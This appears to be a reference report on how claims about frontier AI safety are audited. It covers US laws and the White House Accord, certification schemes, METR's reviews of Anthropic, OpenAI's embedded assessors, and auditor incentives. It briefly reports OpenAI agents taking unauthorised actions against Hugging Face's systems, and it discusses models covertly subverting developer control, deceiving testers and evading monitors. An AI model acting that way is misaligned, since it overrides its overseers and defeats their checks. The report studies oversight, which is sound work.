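California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, relies on publication and on penalties for false statements. It applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report any critical safety incident to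 the office within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

As signed, the law does not require a company to hire an auditor. The company must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it may lawfully report that they took no part. It may also redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full version for five years.

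Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework commits a violation, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each one. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which might well cover the head of safety who did not know about the two-day repair. This exception is fair to the individual, but it also gives managers a reason not to check too carefully. A duty to check the log before signing would remove that reason.

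*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to verify what the companies say. So far, verification is the less developed part. The state receives documents that the companies write, and Ziosi accepts that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Employees may be the best early source of evidence that contradicts those documents, because the law protects them from retaliation if they report catastrophic risks.

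Ziosi adds that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The governor of New York signed that state's version, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the terms the governor announced, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. A new office in the state's financial regulator will assess the developers and report every year. Developers that fail to report or make false statements can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The announced terms did not include a compulsory independent audit, but an office with its own staff could do some of an auditor's work if it obtains more than the published protocols.

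Penalties of this size matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars mainly because of the publicity they bring. If a violation has a 5% chance of being discovered, a $1 million fine offsets a gain of only $50,000.

### A federal draft with licensed auditors

The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go further and create a licensed auditing profession. The auditors, called "independent verification organizations", would audit whether a developer complied with the bill's rules on transparency and auditing. They would also assess whether the developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring are good enough.

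The first job is verification in the ISO/IEC sense, since it concerns things that have already happened. The second is difficult because the draft counts risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. An auditor would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of helping someone build a biological weapon. Auditors could not settle that from logs, and two honest auditors could easily disagree. Their reports would be more useful if they stated the two conclusions separately, so that a doubtful judgement about benefits did not obscure a firm finding that staff had skipped a test.

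Some of the draft's other definitions would affect what auditors look at:

- A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose group had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. The count includes later fine-tuning. A dangerous model trained more efficiently would fall outside the definition.
- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, through particular routes such as help with weapons or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
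- A critical safety incident includes any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. Read literally, that could cover a safety filter that crashed for four hours.
- A substantial modification is a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Examples are releasing the weights or adding a feature.

The last definition partly settles which changes should make an audit finding lapse, because it covers deployment as well as the weights. A company would still make the initial decision about whether a change was significant.

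The auditors' reports would go to a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for analysis, so the government could compare auditors and identify any that never found problems. The draft also has a section on protecting whistleblowers and another on the "federalization" of state laws about model development, so it could displace parts of those laws if Congress passed it.

### The White House Accord

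The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 have promised outside audits without any law requiring them. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed alongside President Trump, and "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The text, much of which appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), sets out four layers:

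1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They also have to ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team ensures that the controls "are operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same question from outside.
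4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

For the example claim, the third layer comes close to what a customer needs. An external auditor would have to check whether controls are operating as intended, which includes whether a filter is on. But under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and no one has a duty to publish them. The layers also do not specify what access the auditor gets or what records the company must keep.

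*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord has no penalty for breaking a promise, though a company that publicly claimed an audit it never commissioned might face action from the consumer protection agency, as Workado did over its accuracy claim. The signatories left open turning the steps into law, according to the text in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

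The September text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX took part as the owner of xAI.

| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
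| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Make public a plan and timetable for its technical safeguards | December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for its own controls into force | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord | January 2027 |

The board meeting is only a goal. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" for it. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline by February without an auditor having tested anything.

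The order of the deadlines also matters, because auditors need criteria to audit against and each company must hire its auditor at least a month before its own minimum standards are due. If the company then writes weak standards, the auditor can truthfully report that the company meets them. An auditor hired early could object to weak standards, but one who helped write the standards would later be reviewing their own work.

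Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of the auditors' work.

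Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. The objection is still correct, as the text of the four layers shows. Accreditation is less clearly the right remedy. It would keep out firms with no relevant training, but it could also exclude small research groups that are better than any accounting firm at finding dangerous behaviour in models. Desai concedes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the necessary skills, which is an argument for mixed teams.

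Defining independence would not be enough by itself. New York's hiring law defines an independent auditor, but Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that the definition covers only who controls the auditor, not whether the auditor's tools share the audited system's blind spots or whether the employer could have altered the evidence.

### What a certificate lets a reader conclude

Certificates and auditors' reports are voluntary unless a contract requires them, and customers often see them long before a regulator asks any questions. Three common ones support quite different conclusions.

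| Document | What a reader can conclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certifier found that the company's system for managing AI met the standard | Whether any particular model is safe or passed its tests |
| SOC 2 report | An accountant gave an opinion on the controls the report describes | Systems outside the report's scope, and how the model behaves |
| AIUC-1 certification | An AI agent met the scheme's requirements, including technical tests | Changes since the last test, and attacks the testers did not try |

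ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. To be certified, a company has to show, among other things, that it assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns responsibility for them and corrects problems. The certifier samples documents and interviews staff. A certified company could follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model, if the procedures allowed it. For the example claim, the certificate is some evidence that someone was responsible for the filter, but it gives no evidence about whether the filter was on in March.

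A SOC 2 report always covers security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on one date, so a claim about a whole month needs a Type II report. If the company had listed the safety filter among its controls, the accountant would have had to test it. A reader can check for the filter in the report's list of controls and tests, but can't infer from a SOC 2 logo on a website that it was tested. The full report is usually available only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential.

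AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, designed AIUC-1 for such agents. Desai reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, now offer AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination. The combination makes sense because the accountant examines the company's controls while the technical testers try to make the agent misbehave. It includes retesting every three months, so a fault that appears at a random moment between tests will be present for about six and a half weeks on average before the next test, which may still miss it. As an insurer, AIUC has good reason to find faults it would have to pay for, but less reason to look for harms its policies exclude.

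ISO/IEC 42006 covers the organisations that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It builds on the general rules for certification bodies and requires them to be impartial, use auditors who understand AI, and allow enough time for the work. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it does not address technology shared by the certifier and the auditee, or the strength of evidence. A certifier could use an AI assistant built on the auditee's own model to read logs that the auditee can rewrite, and neither fact would count against the audit under this standard.

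That is plausible, since auditors in other fields already use automated tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the UK's audit regulator, which found that none of the country's six largest accounting firms formally monitored how these tools affected audit quality.

### Official guidance in Britain

The British government published a toolkit in September 2026 for managing AI risks in the public sector. It relies mainly on self-assessment. A project team lists its risks, records what it has done about them and estimates the risk that remains. Possible measures include testing by people outside the team and keeping logs for later review.

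Ghanem and Al-Bander object that the toolkit treats these measures as either done or not done. A team could lower its risk score by bringing in testers who use the same family of models as the system under test, and by preserving logs that the system's operator can edit. That arrangement scores 0 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. They suggest writing the three independence grades beside each measure. This would be easy to do and a clear improvement, although teams would be grading themselves.

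### The requirements on the two scales

The placements below are this reference's interpretation, because none of these instruments uses either scale. The evidence column gives the lowest grade that would satisfy the requirement, though a careful company could provide stronger evidence. E1 means records the company controls. The audit column gives the nearest AI Assurance Level in Brundage and colleagues' scheme, which fits a certificate or a single-product assessment only loosely.

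| Requirement | Must an outsider check? | Evidence | Nearest audit level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, internal control (from December 2027) | No | E1 | None |
| AI Act, notified body (from December 2027) | Yes | E1, plus any tests the body runs itself | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 access to one system |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Yes, with two exceptions | E1 for the company's report, plus the evaluators' own results | AAL-1 |
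| California's SB 53, as signed | No | E1 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as announced | No independent audit; a state office assesses developers | E1 | None |
| Federal discussion draft | Yes, a licensed organisation | Not set by the definition of an audit | AAL-2 in aim |
| White House Accord | Yes, by promise only | Not specified | AAL-1 or higher, depending on the contract |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes | E1 | None for a model's behaviour |
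| SOC 2 Type II report | Yes | E1, plus the accountant's own tests | None; reasonable assurance on the listed controls |
| AIUC-1 certification | Yes | E1, plus technical tests | Part of AAL-1, for one agent |
| UK public-sector toolkit | No | E1 | None |

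## What have outside reviews of AI companies shown?

Few current rules require leading AI companies to allow outside reviews, so most reviews have happened because a company agreed to one and negotiated the terms. Reviewers have found errors and weak arguments in companies' reports, even when they agreed with the conclusions. But companies have often kept the right to remove evidence from a review before publication.

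### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. Claude would score at most 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for shared components.

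Anthropic also engaged the nonprofit evaluation group METR, which has traditionally not charged AI companies for evaluations but has accepted free access and computing from them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. The reviewers could check directly whether the argument was coherent, but they had to rely on Anthropic for the facts in it, including test results and descriptions of its monitoring. However good their reasoning, the evidence behind their conclusion was no better than E1.

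Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

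These findings are compatible, because a model disposed to cause a catastrophe might still be unable to. But a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities needs new evidence whenever the company builds a stronger model. METR published the review on 20 October, about three months after the date it covered, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. A customer who read "risk was low" in October could not assume that it applied to the model then on sale.

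### What a public reader could not have known

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The examples are still secret, but a hypothetical case shows how such an omission can mislead. Suppose a public report describes two incidents that the monitors caught, and the internal version adds three that they missed. Public readers would see that the monitors caught both incidents in the report, without knowing that the reviewer saw five.

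Before METR's review, the public couldn't tell whether the missing examples suggested that the monitoring was strong or weak. METR reported that they suggested weakness, but readers still can't judge how weak the monitoring was or whether METR interpreted the examples correctly. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic on this point, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent.

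Anthropic may have had a good security reason to withhold the examples. A company in that position could state in the public version whether the omitted material strengthens or weakens its case, and have the reviewer confirm that statement.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that during its checks they made minor wording changes and a methodological improvement but changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers cannot tell from published reviews how often companies use a veto, because vetoed reviews are not published.

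### What reviewers found with more access

METR had reached a similar split verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic report about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Its own later tests helped persuade it, as did the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

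Anthropic surveyed staff about their use of the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake was small, though it mattered more because the survey was also small. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk in any case. A reader who saw only Anthropic's summary could not have found the miscount. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so outsiders could see what the company had first submitted.

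METR obtained far more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

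METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's own index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but when METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. A reviewer with data from only one of these sources would have missed this gap, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

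The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

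Some differences between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report became known. The public version stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it omitted the most important uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

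| | Misalignment review (October) | Research speed assessment (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal risk report only | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report |
| Effort | Relatively lightweight | Eleven weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff |
| Checked directly | Anthropic's reasoning | Anthropic's reasoning, plus METR's own analysis of the data |
| Taken on Anthropic's word | All the internal facts | That the data were genuine and complete |
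| Finding | Risk low, but the case for it inadequate | Progress about twice as fast as before |
| Control over publication | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither | Anthropic could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |

The November assessment was much deeper, yet the public saw a smaller share of its evidence. Deeper access makes this likely because the most informative files are often the most valuable to competitors, but it is not inevitable. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. In October, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

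### Who controls publication?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In private, both companies were asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

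Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises the Reuters investigation, reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial limits. Some contracts Reuters examined barred evaluators from disclosing confidential information without the company's permission.

Anthropic told Reuters that its existing evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it initially kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new organisations. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of evaluations. It said it removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose when it had made substantial changes.

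Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with its contract for METR's misalignment review, which appeared a week later. The contract let Anthropic veto the review, even though METR was an established partner. This is probably because the contract predated Anthropic's new policy. Anthropic announced new terms for METR on 15 October. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

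Whether a company can veto a review or only redact parts of it makes a large difference. A veto lets the company prevent an unfavourable review from being published. If the company can only redact, and the reviewer may state that a passage is missing and that it mattered, readers know to be less confident.

A company can also influence a review more subtly, by commenting on its text. In August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had taken unauthorised actions against the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and examined more than a thousand records of what the agents did. Radar Digital reports that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their text after comments from OpenAI, which could also remove non-public information. The investigators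 said that, apart from exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing important to their conclusions. A company's comments can correct mistakes, but a change of emphasis can alter what readers remember even if no facts are removed. Publishing the comments with the report would let readers judge their effect.

Companies can also limit what becomes public by withholding a model from reviewers. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not give Britain's AI Security Institute their new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

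### Assessors inside OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four "embedded assessors", outside groups whose staff work within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their tasks, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the detail.

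| Assessor | What it examines | Announced access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Goodfire | The models' internal workings during training | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records |
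| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

The table covers different kinds of work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, which seems fair. If OpenAI directs the work, it would probably count as a first-party check under the ISO/IEC definition. METR, by contrast, is to set its own priorities within the chosen training run, so it can look for failures that OpenAI did not suggest.

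Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains the pilot's terms clearly. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on requests for further access, though Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

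Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under the agreement it cannot publish any results about such models. If the released models behaved well and the internal one deceived its testers, the public report could describe only the good behaviour. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings and could act on them, but the omission is still serious for the public.

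Apollo's terms also prevent it from publishing what employees say in interviews unless it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI provides a "formal attestation", a statement from the company. If an engineer told Apollo that a safety filter was off for two days, for example, Apollo would have to find a record of the gap or ask OpenAI to confirm it. This rule lets the company decide whether an uncorroborated account becomes public, though asking for corroboration is sensible. If OpenAI confirms the account, readers get a self-declaration in place of what the engineer said. If it refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

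Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

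OpenAI has a point about the lack of standards, and it let the assessors in though no law required it to. But their access falls well short of what Altman promised, because an ordinary employee, unlike the assessors, can ask a colleague an awkward question without telling management first.

### The dispute with Apollo Research

Apollo Research planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for them to investigate: whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

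Less than a month after the announcement, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both statements. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the agreed claims.

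OpenAI's announcement partly supports Apollo's complaint. For the first stage alone, OpenAI promised selected "public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data, test results and monitoring systems. That sounds broader than part of one model's training. But "selected" didn't specify which models or checkpoints, and Chen's reference to "initial access" suggests that OpenAI may have planned to add more later. Without the contract and the access requests, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI broke an agreement or the two sides never agreed on the details. The talks were still under way in early December.

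If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could examine only part of the first of its four questions, and for only one model. It could not tell whether models had misbehaved in internal use, because that evidence comes from after training. A clean result would then be very weak evidence about OpenAI's models in general. The dispute shows why it matters to settle the scope and the required records before an audit begins, as Zhao advises.

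Apollo Research had also insisted on "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, an evaluator might have had to either accept the narrower scope in silence or withdraw without saying why.

### Did the companies change anything?

OpenAI has said that outside assessments help "protect against blind spots" (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). This works only if a company acts on what the assessors find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies had done so.

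The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 1,120 separate findings. They classified 211 as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

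A fix counted as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding, so the 86% does not measure how often companies ignored a problem. A company that quietly strengthened a filter after reading a report would count among the 154. The sample also includes academic studies that no company asked for, and companies may respond more often to reviewers they invited. Anthropic's planned corrections to its February report suggest that companies sometimes do respond to invited reviewers.

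A silent fix is worse than a documented one because the original evaluators don't know there is a new safeguard to test, and customers can't tell whether the company repaired the fault or ignored it. The Belfer Center study therefore recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and checking the repairs.

### What payment does to findings

METR and Transluce took no fee for the assessments described above, but future auditors will probably charge one. The White House Accord, for example, has companies appoint their own external auditors. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows what can happen when companies choose and pay their auditors.

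Some factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a new system at 473 factories over two years. About half the factories, chosen at random, moved to the new system, and the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

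The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory could not reward a kind report.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

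Under the old system, auditors typically reported pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to hiring more honest auditors. The factories also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

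### How far the experiment applies to AI

The experiment is good evidence that auditors' incentives can change what they report, and this does not seem specific to pollution. It is weaker evidence about which reform AI auditing needs, because the new system combined several changes whose separate effects are hard to distinguish. Paying auditors centrally without back-checks might achieve much less.

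| Change in Gujarat | Possible version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator draws auditors from an approved list | Few groups have the skills, and many have ties to the companies |
| Central payment | Companies pay a levy into a common fund | Auditors may still depend on the company for access |
| Back-checks | A second team repeats a sample of the tests | The model may have changed, and judgements are hard to repeat |
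| Pay for accuracy | A bonus for matching the second team's results | Auditors may avoid unusual but correct conclusions |

Back-checks would work best for claims that resemble a pollution reading, such as a test score or whether a filter blocked a particular request. If a second team repeated a random fifth of an auditor's tests, an auditor who had falsified ten results would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them rechecked. The company would have to preserve the exact model version and settings for this. METR's conclusion that a risk report was inadequate can't be checked against a measurement, so a second team could disagree with it without either team being dishonest.

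Personal ties, as well as money, can influence a reviewer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only the authority that Anthropic allows it. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

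The objection about authority is correct. Anthropic does not pay METR but does decide whether to let it in, so METR does not fit neatly on Ghanem and Al-Bander's P axis, which grades who controls the auditor. The suggestion that METR cannot act as a meaningful check is harder to reconcile with its reviews, which sharply and publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in May, October and November. That may be because Anthropic was right each time, but nobody has run the equivalent of a back-check to find out.

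The last difference is in the consequences of an honest report. Gujarat's regulator could penalise or even close a factory because of a truthful reading. An AI company usually faces embarrassment at most after an unfavourable review, and it can decline to invite the reviewer back. Paying AI auditors from a central fund would remove their fear of losing a fee, but they would still have a reason to be lenient if they needed the company's permission to enter.

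## How do other safety-critical industries check such claims?

Inspectors in many dangerous industries have a legal right to enter a company's premises, while AI auditors usually need the company's permission. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices also demand stronger evidence where a failure would do more harm, and they have had decades to find out where their checks fail.

### Aircraft software

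US and European rules sort aircraft failures into five categories, from catastrophic to no effect, and the worse the failure, the rarer it has to be. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains one derivation of the strictest rate. Suppose an airliner type has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million flight hours. Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures apiece, or 100 per aircraft. Each failure can then happen only about once in a billion flight hours if no such loss is to be expected in the life of the fleet.

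Aviation software gets a level based on the worst failure it could contribute to. The levels come from DO-178C, an industry document that aviation authorities accept as a basis for approving software. Each level has a list of objectives, some of which need an independent check.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | With an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
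| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | Higher than for Level C | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) confirms the numbers of objectives. The independence figures come from Rapita Systems, which sells services to aircraft software developers. Another common set of independence figures is three lower at every level from A to D.

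Level B has only seven more objectives than Level C, but many more of its checks must be independent. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists 13 of these, including the check that the source code meets its detailed requirements. "Independent" means only that someone other than the author does the check, so a colleague can do it.

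Testing can't confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. DO-178C calls instead for evidence that the software is correct, but Rushby points out that it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures. Rushby's preferred answer is to estimate the probability that the software has no dangerous fault. If engineers are 99.9% sure of that, and a faulty version would fail once in a million hours, the estimated rate is one failure in a billion hours. But the 99.9% is the engineers' judgement, and they can't measure that probability directly.

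Holloway and Graydon explain that DO-178C relies on a separate safety assessment to identify the hazards, set the right requirements and choose the software's level. A developer can therefore follow DO-178C perfectly and still produce dangerous software if one of the requirements is dangerous.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) treats DO-178C as one acceptable way to show compliance, so a company may propose another. A company that chooses DO-178C must give the agency any supporting data it requests. If the company modifies approved software, it must analyse what the change affects and repeat the relevant checks.

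### Industrial control systems

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents in factories, railways and chemical plants. IEC (2004), a guide from the standard's publisher, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. If a worker lifts the cover by 5 mm, the machine must stop the blade within a second. How reliably it must do so depends on how badly the blade could injure someone and how often workers lift the cover.

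The standard expresses this reliability as a safety integrity level, or SIL. The failure rates below apply to equipment that has to act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown valve.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Who must assess it, at a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | An independent person or department |
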